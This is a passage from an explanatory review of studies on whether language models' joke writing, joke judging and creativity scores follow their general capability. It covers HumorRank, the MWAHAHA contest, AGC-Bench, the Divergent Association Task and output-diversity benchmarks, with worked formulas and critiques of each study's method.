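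Narad and colleagues also report that no model covered more than 60% of the 100 elements that models missed most often. One cartoon shows a woman in bed beside a snow globe with a snowman inside. She says, "I think the Manhattan skyline is getting suspicious." Only 17% of models worked out that her partner is a snow globe of Manhattan and that she is cheating on him with the snowman. In another joke, a distressed elf reads a message that goes "way, way beyond jolly." No model realized that the elf was describing an inappropriate advance by Santa, the elf's boss.

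These failures probably don't come mainly from models avoiding offensive material, since toxic or shocking humor is about as common among the hard elements as in the whole set. Puns are slightly less common among the hard elements, which suggests that wordplay is easier for models than situations like the snow globe's affair.

The hard set leaves more room for scores to improve but measures them less precisely. With only 100 elements, two models scoring around 60% must differ by about 14 points before the gap is convincing. The researchers also chose these elements because the models they tested had failed on them, and some of those failures may have come from unlucky grading or a debatable answer key. A new model that was no better overall would probably score higher on this set than the tested models did, because the elements weren't chosen based on its failures.

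Ranking tests are easier to make difficult, but the added difficulty may not measure understanding. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of tests for advanced models, replaced the choice between two captions with a longer list of one top-ten caption and others ranked around 1,000th, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Zhou and colleagues instead compared captions ranked in the 30s with captions ranked in the 300s. Their experts averaged only 62% on these pairs, and their trained model scored 63%. As the captions get closer in quality, the answer key depends more on small differences in noisy reader ratings, and stronger reasoning helps less.

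## Whether stronger models write funnier jokes

Strong language models probably write better jokes than weak ones, but there is little evidence that this holds among the strongest. A large tournament judged by language models ranks the competing models in roughly the order expected from ordinary benchmarks. But when people voted on jokes written for similar prompts, a cheap model with simple instructions tied for first place against systems built on more powerful models.

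### A tournament with machine judges

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) ran a tournament among nine models, each of which wrote a joke for each of 700 prompts. Three hundred prompts were news headlines from MWAHAHA, a public joke-writing competition. The other 400 came from the Humor Transfer Bench, which has eight kinds of prompt, including neutral facts, everyday life and quotations. A language model judged the jokes two at a time. The nine models form 36 pairs, so the 700 prompts produced 25,200 comparisons.

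The main judge was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ajayi and Mitra instructed it to analyze both jokes using categories from the General Theory of Verbal Humor, pick a winner or declare a tie, and label what worked in the winner and what failed in the loser. They chose this method after simpler ones failed. When they had a judge score jokes one at a time on four qualities, 88.5% of about 12,000 scores were exactly 70 out of 100.

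They turned the contests into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor a rating *R* and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

If model A wins 75 of 100 contests against model B, the formula puts A's rating 191 points above B's. With an average rating of 1,000, A gets about 1,095 and B about 905. Ratings for two models only restate the score, but they become useful when there is a third. If B also beats C 75% of the time, C's rating is another 191 points lower, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. With nine models, a computer searches for the ratings that make all the recorded results most probable.

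| Model | Parameters, where the name states them | Rating on eight kinds of prompt | Rating on headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | | 1,315 | 1,308 |
| Kimi K2 | | 1,242 | 1,157 |
| HumorGen-7B | 7 billion | 1,098 | 1,093 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | | 1,054 | 1,038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 1,024 | 1,115 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1,010 | 1,015 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 943 | 977 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 792 | 761 |
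| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | 524 | 537 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The order depends little on the type of prompt, since the two sets of ratings have a rank correlation of 0.95.

Ajayi and Mitra conclude that funniness goes with mastery of comic technique and not with size alone, but size is not the same as general capability. Qwen 3 32B outranked Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than twice its size, but Qwen 3 is also newer, and newer models tend to do more with fewer parameters. Apart from HumorGen, which they had trained to write jokes, the order looks much like a ranking by general capability. The main exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of mid-2025, on the mixed prompts but not on the headlines. As with HumorBench, the wide range of models makes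 a match between funniness and capability easier to find.

The evidence for technique comes from the judge's labels. GPT-5's winning jokes stood out as concise and incongruous, and HumorGen's as absurd. Llama's wins relied heavily on wordplay, and the judge called about half of its losing jokes clichéd. The labels describe how the jokes differ but can't show that technique matters more than capability. The judge chose the winner and wrote the labels in the same answer, and no human expert checked the labels. Better technique may also be a result of greater capability.

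### The small model that beat larger ones

HumorGen-7B's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that being funny takes general intelligence. The model outranked GPT OSS 120B, which is 17 times its size, on both sets of prompts. Its ratings on the mixed prompts imply that it would win 85% of contests against Llama 3.3 70B and 96% against Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of the same size without the special training. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), the paper about the model, reports that three versions trained differently all ranked above GPT OSS 120B on a set of 50 headlines.

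If a small model can write jokes this well, models may be able to become funny without strong general capability. However, HumorGen learned through distillation, in which a small model trains on the output of larger ones, so its jokes may depend partly on the larger models' capability. Ajayi and Mitra also created the Humor Transfer Bench and the tournament in which their model did so well. Nothing suggests that they favored it, but a win in a tournament run by other researchers would be more convincing.

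The result also depends on the judges. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, evaluated all the contests too, and on each set of prompts its ranking differed from Llama's in the order of only two of the 36 pairs of models. Llama did not seem to favor its own jokes, since it ranked them eighth. Two language models may still share tastes that people don't have, so Ajayi and Mitra asked three people to judge 90 pairs of jokes without knowing which models had written them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.42 among the three people and 0.43 when Llama was included. Llama therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately. Ninety pairs of jokes are also too few to check the ranking, since they average only 2.5 per pair of models.

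Ajayi and Mitra rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges because each picked its own joke 87.5% of the time in a trial with five headlines. Gemini's choices look biased, since it won only 63% of its headline contests when Llama was the judge. But GPT-5 won 84% under Llama too, so it may have picked its own jokes mostly because they were better.

### What human voters chose

The competition that supplied the headlines, MWAHAHA ("Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate"), had human judges. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirty-seven teams entered programs that wrote short jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, or funny captions for GIFs. To discourage programs from reciting old jokes, the organizers required each joke to include an unusual pair of words or respond to a recent headline. Voters saw two jokes and chose the funnier one. According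 to MWAHAHA's *Results* page, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organizers also paid people to vote through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The organizers too computed Bradley-Terry ratings.

As a baseline, the organizers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with simple prompts. The baseline tied for first place in every part of the competition. Most of the elaborate systems rated only slightly higher, and their confidence intervals overlapped with the baseline's.

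Tikhonov and Ivanov therefore shared first place in English and Chinese with the baseline. Their system had far greater resources than the baseline, since it chose from candidate jokes written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their system's English rating was 1,041 (95% confidence interval 1,009 to 1,064).

MWAHAHA ranked teams' systems and HumorRank ranked models, so their rankings can't be compared place by place. But they clearly differ in how much the stronger model matters. On HumorRank's headlines, GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 192 points, which implies it would win three contests in four. In MWAHAHA, people's votes could not separate Flash from a system that picks from GPT-5's and Claude's jokes, though that system should have won at least as easily. Even with a lead of 50 points, it would win only 57% of the time.

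Differences in taste may explain some of this. Suppose a joke writer wins 75% of contests before a consistent judge, but half of a crowd's votes are random. The writer's share of the crowd's votes falls to 62.5%, and the gap in ratings shrinks from 191 points to 89. A single model judging every contest by the same instructions will therefore tend to produce wider gaps than a crowd. The selection stage may also have picked the wrong jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov had planned to adjust it with votes from the competition's trial round, but the procedure did not allow this, so they relied on the preferences of visitors to their own website.

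In the trial round, one English entry scored 1,282, well ahead of the baseline at 1,096, while the last scored 869, according to the organizers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025). In the final vote, no English system was clearly ahead of the baseline. Voters can therefore tell good systems from bad ones, but their votes give no evidence that a stronger underlying model makes the good ones funnier.

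### Models against people

HumorRank and MWAHAHA compare models with each other. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people at Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny reply to a prompt. One reply to the prompt "A taxi driver who has awakened" has the driver offering to make the traffic jam "disappear".

The researchers took 200 prompts, half of them pictures, from two websites where people post replies and vote on them. For each prompt they chose the human reply with the most votes, one with an average number and the one with the fewest. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also each wrote a reply. The two controls were a deliberately serious answer from GPT-4.1 and a popular joke from a different prompt. Four native Japanese speakers rated each reply from 0 to 4 on funniness and five other qualities,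 including relatability, which the researchers call empathy. Nobody rated two replies to the same prompt.

| Reply | Funniness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.62 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1, serious answer | 0.98 | 2.02 |
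| Joke from another prompt | 0.68 | 0.73 |

All three models did better than the least popular human replies but worse than the average ones. Gemini came close to average. Sakabe and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to empathy because, of the five qualities, it showed the largest gap between the models and the best human replies. One prompt asked players to tear up a coupon and say a line. The winning human reply was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" GPT-4.1 joked that the coupon now had zero calories. It is easy to see why a funeral home should not invite customers back, but the calorie joke has no obvious connection to coupons.

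However, being relatable isn't enough to make an answer funny. GPT-4.1's serious answers scored higher on empathy than its jokes did, but raters found the serious answers much less funny. The models seem to have trouble writing lines that are both surprising and relatable.

The comparison with the top human replies was also unfair to the models. Those replies had beaten at least nine others, and often a hundred or more, while each model had one attempt. Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that many studies make the same mistake, comparing a model's unfiltered output with jokes that people have already selected. The average human reply is a fairer comparison, although it also comes from someone who plays the game by choice. The study is weak evidence about general capability because it includes only three models, and their scores would match any given ranking by chance one time in six.

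Joe Toplyn tested his joke-writing program, Witscript, against a writer for a late-night television show. He prepared eight topics from news headlines. The writer and Toplyn, using Witscript, each had three days to produce jokes and choose the best one for each topic. Mike Perkins, a stand-up comedian, then performed two sets in North Hollywood without knowing which jokes came from the program. Each set covered all eight topics, with four jokes by the writer and four by Witscript, and the second set switched the source of the joke for each topic.

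Toplyn and his co-author Ori Amir measured the laughter in decibel-seconds, which combine loudness and duration. Before an audience of 35, Witscript's jokes averaged 106 and the writer's 104. Before an audience of 15, Witscript's averaged 66 and the writer's 99. Witscript got the biggest laugh of the first night, at 241. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a real gap. With four jokes on each side, a difference within one set could reach significance only if every joke from one side beat every joke from the other.

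Toplyn and Amir still conclude that writing monologue jokes is not AI-complete, because some of the program's jokes did better than some of the professional's. That standard is easy to meet, since even a mediocre writer occasionally outdoes a good one. The test also used only one system, which combined an OpenAI model with Toplyn's own joke recipes. It shows that a program under expert direction can amuse an audience, but not whether a stronger model would have amused it more.

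### The puns in a system card

Comparing models from one company comes closer to answering that question. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview has a "new ability to come up with novel puns", and that its earlier Opus models mostly recycled puns found online. One of the three examples Anthropic gives is "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much projection." Another is about a Bayesian (a statistician who revises probabilities as evidence comes in) who will "probably" be at a party but promises an update.

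If Anthropic is right, joke writing improved along with general capability from one generation to the next. But the company doesn't say how many puns the model wrote, how many were good, or how anyone checked that they were new. Its third example is about a philosopher who is always "Kierke-guarding his options." All three puns introduce a member of a profession and end on a word from that person's field, much like the templates that JAPE filled in during the 1990s. The model presumably arrived at this template without being given it, but three jokes of one type are weak evidence of broad comic ability.

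The same document has better examples of unrequested wit. Anthropic's staff have a Claude bot in their group chat, with instructions to speak when someone addresses it or when it has something thoughtful or funny to add. When a colleague asked which training run it would undo, the bot answered, "whichever one taught me to say 'i don't have preferences'". The reply fits the question because it states a preference about having been trained to deny having any. It supports the LessWrong commenter who found models funnier when they weren't trying to write jokes. The staff published only their favorites, so the examples show how funny the model can be but not how often it is.

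### Strong mathematics and weak jokes

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Yet some readers find the jokes of leading models weak. One of them, who wrote LaughBench, got no more than an occasional smile from the jokes.

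Jokes could track capability well even if every model were a poor comedian, as long as stronger models were reliably funnier than weaker ones. Some people argue that jokes don't measure capability, because a system that can help settle the most famous problem in mathematics is obviously capable even if it jokes badly. This argument confuses a low score with a low correlation. It also assumes that the proof reflects general capability, and not a talent limited to subjects where a computer can check each step. HumorRank suggests that jokes do track capability for models that are far apart, since its ratings imply that GPT-5 would beat Llama 3.3 70B in 95% of contests. If human voters confirmed that pattern across many models, including the best ones, it would show that jokes measure capability, even if few people laughed. MWAHAHA gives some support to the opposite view, because a weaker model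 did as well as stronger ones.

Others conclude that the capability isn't general. On their view, Claude excels at mathematics but lacks something that people use everywhere, such as the ability to foresee what a listener will think, and its jokes reveal the gap. This follows only if joke writing draws on abilities that many other tasks also need, since a model that lacked only a narrow knack for jokes could still be capable at nearly everything else. The view would be undermined if modest training made a model funny and improved nothing else. HumorGen may be an example, but only language models have ranked it against larger ones, and its ratings don't measure its other abilities. The view would also be weakened if models became good at other work that depends on anticipating people, such as teaching or negotiating, while their jokes stayed weak. If models fell behind at all these tasks together,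 that would be good evidence for the view.

The same combination of talents would not seem strange in a person. If Greengross and Miller's correlation of 0.25 between humor and abstract reasoning held at the extremes, someone four standard deviations above average in reasoning would be expected to be only one above average in humor. That person would reason better than almost everyone but be funnier than only about 84% of people, which is far from enough to earn a living from comedy. Few people would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence, and anyone who concludes it about Claude has to explain why a machine should meet a stricter standard.

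The proof and the jokes were also tested under different conditions, though both readings treat them as equal trials. An expert guided Claude's approach to the proof, which ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the proof became widely known because it succeeded. Most people who test a model's humor ask for a joke and judge the first answer. Among tests of humor, the Witscript experiment came closest to the conditions of the proof. An expert directed the program and discarded its failures, and the audience laughed about as much as it did for a professional. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from how people use the models.

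A fairer test would give models ranging from weak to strong the same time, instructions and number of drafts, and have people vote blind on the results, with professional jokes mixed in. MWAHAHA has already shown that the voting is practical, but its organizers entered only one plain model and would need to enter many.

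## Whether creativity scores track general capability

HumorRank compared only nine models, and HumorBench's correlations used at most nine. Creativity researchers have tested far more models, and their largest study includes humor. They find that stronger models usually give better answers to creative requests, but not more varied ones, and on some tests their answers are less varied.

### One factor behind 67 tests

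To build AGC-Bench, Beaty and colleagues screened 3,101 papers published from 2018 to 2025 and found 497 tests of machine creativity. They adapted 78 of these to run in the same software and reported results from the 67 text-based ones. The tests cover six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humor. In one problem-solving item, the model has to explain how to realign a stuck metal drawer with objects such as a hand towel, a bottle opener and an ice cube tray. In one humor test, it has to write a "shower thought", a funny observation about everyday life of the kind people post on Reddit.

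The researchers gave up to 50 items from each test to 83 models released between 2024 and 2026. Because the tests use different scales, they converted every score into standard deviations above or below the average model, then averaged each model's converted scores into a composite. Claude Opus 4.7 came first at 0.80, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at 0.74.

They then ran a factor analysis on the six domain scores. If every pair among *k* domains has the same correlation *r*, the first factor accounts for this share of the variation:

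share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

In AGC-Bench, a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in scores across six domains, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.78 between domains. If the domains were unrelated, that factor would account for one sixth, or about 17%. No other factor accounted for more than 8%.

Each domain's correlation with the factor, called its loading, was between 0.87 and 0.94. Squaring the lowest loading shows that the factor accounts for at least 76% of the variance in humor scores among models. A model's scores for metaphors, stories and scientific ideas therefore predict its humor score fairly well. This is strong evidence that humor scores reflect more than practice in a narrow genre.

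The humor score may cover more than joke writing, though, since the selection rules also allowed tests in which a model judges creative work. Shared scoring could also strengthen the factor, because the same few LLM judges (language models that score other models' answers) marked many different tests, and a model whose style they liked would have gained in several domains at once. One factor accounted for 85.5% of the variation on tests scored by LLM judges, compared with 73.6% on tests scored by formulas, such as an exact match with a reference answer.

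The exact order of the best models means little. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked 14th, while a "fast" version, apparently the same model served at higher speed, ranked 6th. Newer versions did not always outrank older ones, and Kimi K2.6 came 17th, behind two earlier Kimi models at 10th and 11th. Some models were also uneven across domains, such as Kimi K2.5, which ranked first of all 83 models in problem solving but outside the top five in every other domain.

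### How closely creativity follows ordinary tests

Beaty and colleagues compared the composite with many measures of general capability. The table gives a selection.

| Ordinary test | What it covers | Models | Rank correlation with creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Math Index | Mathematics | 53 | 0.53 |
| Letter-string analogies | Finding rules in a shuffled alphabet | 82 | 0.55 |
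| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many academic subjects | 57 | 0.62 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of knowledge, reasoning, programming and agent tasks | 74 | 0.77 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | Programming | 69 | 0.78 |
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions about images | 35 | 0.85 |

The correlation of 0.77 with the Intelligence Index is the most relevant, because that index comes closest to measuring general capability. With 74 models, its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.85, which makes it far more precise than HumorBench's similar correlation with a science test. The AGC-Bench paper elsewhere reports the correlation as 0.69, which would still be strong.

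The paper doesn't report a separate correlation between humor and the index. If humor relates to the index only through the common factor, the correlation should be about 0.9 × 0.77, or 0.69. This rough estimate suggests that humor scores track general capability well across a wide range of models.

Two features of the benchmark make this link look stronger than it might be in ordinary creative work. The models range from small ones released in 2024 to the best of early 2026, and a wide range raises correlations. Most of the 78 adapted tests also reward some form of correctness, so a model that solves more riddles or matches more reference answers will look more creative even if it is only more accurate.

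Size also matters, but less than the correlation between total parameters and creativity suggests. That correlation was 0.69 among 42 models with published sizes. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word, and the correlation with these active parameters was only 0.37. Extra parameters may therefore help mainly by storing knowledge, though models with more total parameters also tend to be newer.

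### Can creativity be separated from capability?

Beaty and colleagues call the creativity factor "separable" from intelligence, partly because scores on the creative tasks still correlated after they removed the influence of reasoning, which they measured with the letter-string analogies. When they repeated the factor analysis with that influence removed, one factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variation.

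The factor was almost certain to survive this test. The analogy score shares only about 30% of its variation with the composite (0.55²), so removing it leaves most of what the domains have in common. Each domain should correlate with the analogies at about 0.5. Removing them would then lower the average correlation between two domains from 0.78 to

(0.78 − 0.5²)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.71.

With that correlation, the formula gives the first factor a share of 76%, almost exactly what the researchers found. The analogies were too weakly related to the creativity tests to make the factor disappear, whether or not it mostly reflects general capability.

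The Intelligence Index would be a stronger control, since it shares up to 59% of its variation with the composite. The same arithmetic suggests that one factor would still account for roughly two thirds of the variation left after that control. Creativity tests probably share something that the index doesn't measure, but it could be skill at writing long passages, following elaborate instructions, or producing a style that LLM judges rate highly, rather than creativity.

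A better test would add ordinary writing tasks, such as summaries and business letters, to the factor analysis. If they loaded on the creativity factor as strongly as stories and jokes do, "writing ability" would be a better name for that factor. If they formed a separate factor, the claim of separability would be much more convincing.

The best existing evidence that creativity is separable from general capability is that the composite creativity score predicts how well a model's ratings of creative work agree with people's, even after controlling for reasoning and knowledge. The composite therefore contains some information that reasoning and knowledge tests lack, although recognizing creative work isn't the same as producing it.

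### People and models on the same five tasks

AGC-Bench also includes a smaller comparison with people. Beaty and colleagues gave 201 people and 80 models five tasks: unusual uses for objects, scientific ideas, design problems, metaphors and short stories. Programs scored each answer by how far apart in meaning its words and ideas were, with an adjustment for length.

The top-scoring uses for a brick were partly jokes. The top-scoring person suggested using one as a visual aid for a class on updating devices in time, a play on "bricked", meaning permanently broken. The top-scoring model, Kimi K2, proposed a gavel that mutes everyone on a Zoom call when someone slams it on the desk. The scoring programs measured only distance in meaning, so neither answer could earn points directly for its wit.

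Models were more consistent across the five tasks than people were. The researchers measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is 0 when tasks have nothing in common and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people. Alpha rises with the number of tasks, so the average correlation between two tasks is easier to interpret:

average correlation = α/(*k* − (*k* − 1)α).

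With five tasks, this gives 0.26 for models and 0.13 for people. Creativity seems more general in models than in people, but on these tasks it isn't very general in either. The average correlation between AGC-Bench's six domains was far higher, at 0.78, partly because a domain score averages many tests and so contains less random error.

The gap between models and people may be partly due to the models varying more in ability. The models ranged from weak to very strong, while people differ less in their general command of language. A person may also tire or lose interest halfway through, which would lower consistency for reasons unrelated to creativity.

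The top person scored 0.65 and the top model 0.53. The lead is small, and there were two and a half times as many people as models, so an exceptional score was more likely to come from a person. People made up about 71% of the 30 highest scorers, the same as their share of the whole group, so the results don't show that high creativity is more common among people than among models.

These five tasks also ranked models differently from the main benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Ministral 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, ranked 69th on the main benchmark but 3rd on the five tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the plain baseline that tied for first in the MWAHAHA joke contest, ranked 14th on the main benchmark but last on the five tasks. The main benchmark often rewards correct or well-written answers, whereas the five tasks reward distant ideas as long as the answer is on topic.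 A small model can apparently produce distant ideas without being able to use them well.

### Which short tests predict creative writing?

Schapiro and colleagues asked whether short psychological tests can predict how well a model does at longer creative work. They gave 55 models several of these tests, including the Divergent Association Task (DAT), in which the model lists ten nouns as different in meaning as possible.

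To score the DAT, a program represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings is close to 1 when the words are closely related and around 0 when they are not. For *n* words,

DAT = 100/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ(1 − cos(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different words. The score is therefore 100 times the average distance between two words.

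Suppose someone names only three words: cat, dog and thimble. The cosines here are invented for illustration.

| Pair | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Cat, thimble | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Dog, thimble | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The three distances add up to 1.95. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so the sum is 3.90 and the score is 100/6 × 3.90, or 65. Replacing "dog" with "justice" might give distances of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.96, for a score of 92. One pair of related words can therefore lower the score a lot.

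GPT-5.4 scored highest on the real test, at 91.7, but stronger models did not always outscore weaker ones. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.5, ahead of GPT-4o at 84.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 76.7.

The researchers compared the DAT with the Remote Associates Test (RAT), in which a model finds the word that links three others, and with PACE, the test from *Deep Associations, High Creativity*. In PACE, a model writes chains of 20 words, each suggested by the one before, and chains that move further in meaning score higher. The researchers calculated each test's validity, here its plain correlation with a benchmark of creative work, and its specificity, using MMLU-Pro to measure general capability.

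Three of the benchmarks measure creative writing. One consists of LM Arena votes on writing requests. EQ-Bench has Claude Sonnet compare stories and other pieces. The Mazur benchmark has several models grade short stories that must include particular characters, objects and motives. The table lists validity first and specificity second, with an asterisk where the specificity is unlikely to be due to chance.

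| Test | LM Arena votes | EQ-Bench | Mazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.49, 0.39* | 0.76, 0.53* | 0.61, 0.68* |
| PACE | 0.71, 0.41* | 0.71, 0.30 | 0.76, 0.52* |
| RAT | 0.62, 0.15 | 0.44, 0.08 | 0.51, 0.28 |

The RAT predicts writing mostly because stronger models do better at both. Its validity was respectable on all three benchmarks, but little remained after controlling for MMLU-Pro. The DAT was the only test that predicted all three beyond what MMLU-Pro could. When a test has little to do with capability, its specificity can exceed its validity, as it did on the Mazur benchmark, because controlling for capability removes variation in writing scores that the test could not have predicted.

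Explaining a joke resembles the RAT, since both involve finding a hidden link and have a right answer. If the resemblance holds, joke-explanation scores should be a good substitute for a general capability index but add little information beyond it. Joke writing is more open-ended, so it is more likely to measure something else. Nobody has yet calculated specificity for either kind of humor test.

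Requiring the nouns to be relevant seemed to make the DAT a worse predictor. In one variant, a model must name ten nouns that are all associated with a cue word, such as "rock", but are as different from one another as possible. Its inventors hoped to reward ideas for fitting the task as well as for being unusual. The variant's main score did not predict any of the three writing benchmarks.

The DAT's success may be partly due to using MMLU-Pro as the control, because that exam no longer separates the strongest models well. GPT-5 scored 87% on it and GPT-5.4 scored 88%, but their EQ-Bench ratings were 1,301 and 2,019. If GPT-5.4 is more capable in ways that MMLU-Pro can't detect, controlling for MMLU-Pro doesn't remove that advantage from the writing score. The DAT could then seem to predict only creativity when it is partly predicting general progress. Repeating the analysis with a harder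 and broader index would show whether this is the case.

After the control, the DAT also predicted little besides writing. On Kombine, which asks models to invent concepts by blending unrelated things, its validity was 0.69 and its specificity was 0.32, which could be due to chance. On LiveIdeaBench, which asks for research ideas based on one keyword, its validity was 0.23 and its specificity was 0.20. The specificity calculations for these benchmarks covered only about 20 models, so they could have missed a moderate link.

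### Why a perfect predictor cannot be fully specific

A test can be an excellent predictor of creative work and still have low specificity, because the creative work itself depends on capability. Schapiro and colleagues worked out how much this limits any test. They start from the formula

specificity = (*v* − *aR*)/√(1 − *R*²),

where *v* is the test's validity, *a* is its correlation with capability, and *R* is the benchmark's correlation with capability. For LM Arena's creative-writing votes, *R* is 0.87.

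A perfect predictor of those votes would have *v* = 1. Its scores would rise and fall exactly as the votes do, so they would also correlate with capability at 0.87. Putting *a* = *R* into the formula gives

specificity = (1 − 0.87²)/√(1 − 0.87²) = √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49.

A test that predicted the votes perfectly could have a specificity of at most 0.49, because about 76% of the variation in the votes is associated with capability and the test would have to reproduce that part too.

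For an imperfect test, the three correlations still have to be compatible with one another, since two scores that both closely follow a third can't be unrelated. This requirement limits how low *a* can be, and the general bound follows from it:

|specificity| ≤ *v*√(1 − *R*²) + |*R*|√(1 − *v*²).

A test with the RAT's validity of 0.62 could have had a specificity as high as 0.99, but the RAT's was only 0.15, so the bound does not explain its poor result. The formula implies that the RAT correlated with capability at about 0.63 and the DAT at about 0.34. Both figures are approximate because the researchers had MMLU-Pro scores for only some of the models.

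The same trade-off would apply to jokes. If people's votes on jokes correlated strongly with general capability, a test that predicted those votes well would have to correlate with capability too. It would then be a useful measure of capability, but critics could fairly say that it measured little that was specific to humor. Low specificity is therefore a serious fault in a humor test only if the test is meant to measure humor alone.

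### Better answers, but not more varied ones

The creative benchmarks themselves differ greatly in how closely they follow capability. Schapiro and colleagues compared seven of them with MMLU-Pro.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| LM Arena creative writing | People prefer the answer | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench | An LLM judge prefers the piece | 0.77 |
| Kombine | The new concept is surprising, original and useful | 0.61 |
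| Mazur | The story is good and uses every required element | 0.47 |
| LiveIdeaBench | The research ideas are original, clear and feasible | 0.18 |
| NoveltyBench | Repeated answers are good and differ from one another | −0.32 |
| Hivemind | Repeated answers differ from one another | −0.59 |

The first five benchmarks score answers mainly for quality, and all five correlations are positive. The last two measure output diversity, or how much a model's answers differ when someone repeats a request. Their correlations are negative, though the one for NoveltyBench is weak. Gemma 2 2B, a tiny model from 2024 that got only 16% on MMLU-Pro, had the highest NoveltyBench score.

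None of the short tests predicted output diversity, not even the DAT, which asks for words that are as different as possible. A model can give the same ten unrelated nouns every time and still get a high score. The researchers call this mismatch "jagged creativity".

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, also found that variety does not grow with capability. They had models solve practical puzzles, propose scientific ideas and write stories, one step at a time. At each step, the model produced ten possible continuations, and a program grouped those that meant the same thing. The spread across the groups is the semantic entropy,

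*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each group. If all ten continuations express one idea, the entropy is 0. If they express ten equally likely ideas, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

On the practical puzzles, Llama 3.1 405B had slightly lower entropy than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model (2.08 compared with 2.13), but it solved them much better, with an overall score of 0.51 compared with 0.27. Tan and colleagues suspect that training for correct answers has made models explore fewer alternatives.

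The test may have left larger models no room to score higher. Assuming the entropy uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the puzzle scores of 1.96 to 2.19 were all close to the maximum of 2.30. Those scores correspond to between seven and nine equally likely ideas out of ten. The program counted nearly every continuation as a new idea, even for Vicuna 7B, a weak model from 2023. The result is also weak evidence about current models, because none of the 14 model versions tested was among the best of 2026.

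*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that larger models aren't always more creative. The researchers scored more than 20 models on usefulness, originality and surprise. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model got 35.4 out of 100 for overall creativity with 32 billion parameters and 35.3 with 72 billion.

Part of that result comes from their definition of creativity. One of their tasks is answering trivia questions, where usefulness means giving the right answer, originality means giving several different right answers, and surprise means giving a right answer with low confidence. Between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, usefulness rose from 53 to 76, while surprise fell from 20 to 7 because the larger model was more confident in its right answers. Most trivia questions also have only one correct answer, so originality makes little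 sense for them.

### Do the findings conflict?

Researchers often use "divergent" to mean different things, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. Tan and colleagues use it for the spread of ideas across repeated attempts, and "convergent" for how well the final answer works. They report only weak correlations between the two. When their 14 model versions are compared by average puzzle scores, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.49. With so few models this could be chance, but it gives no sign that better problem solvers explore more ideas.

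He et al. use the same two words for types of task, calling trivia and programming convergent, and writing stories or inventing solutions divergent. Across the 13 models in their main comparison, the average scores for the two types have a rank correlation of about 0.80. Both types of score include usefulness, so a stronger model gains on both. This result doesn't contradict the −0.49 figure, which compares variety with quality, because the 0.80 mostly compares quality with quality.

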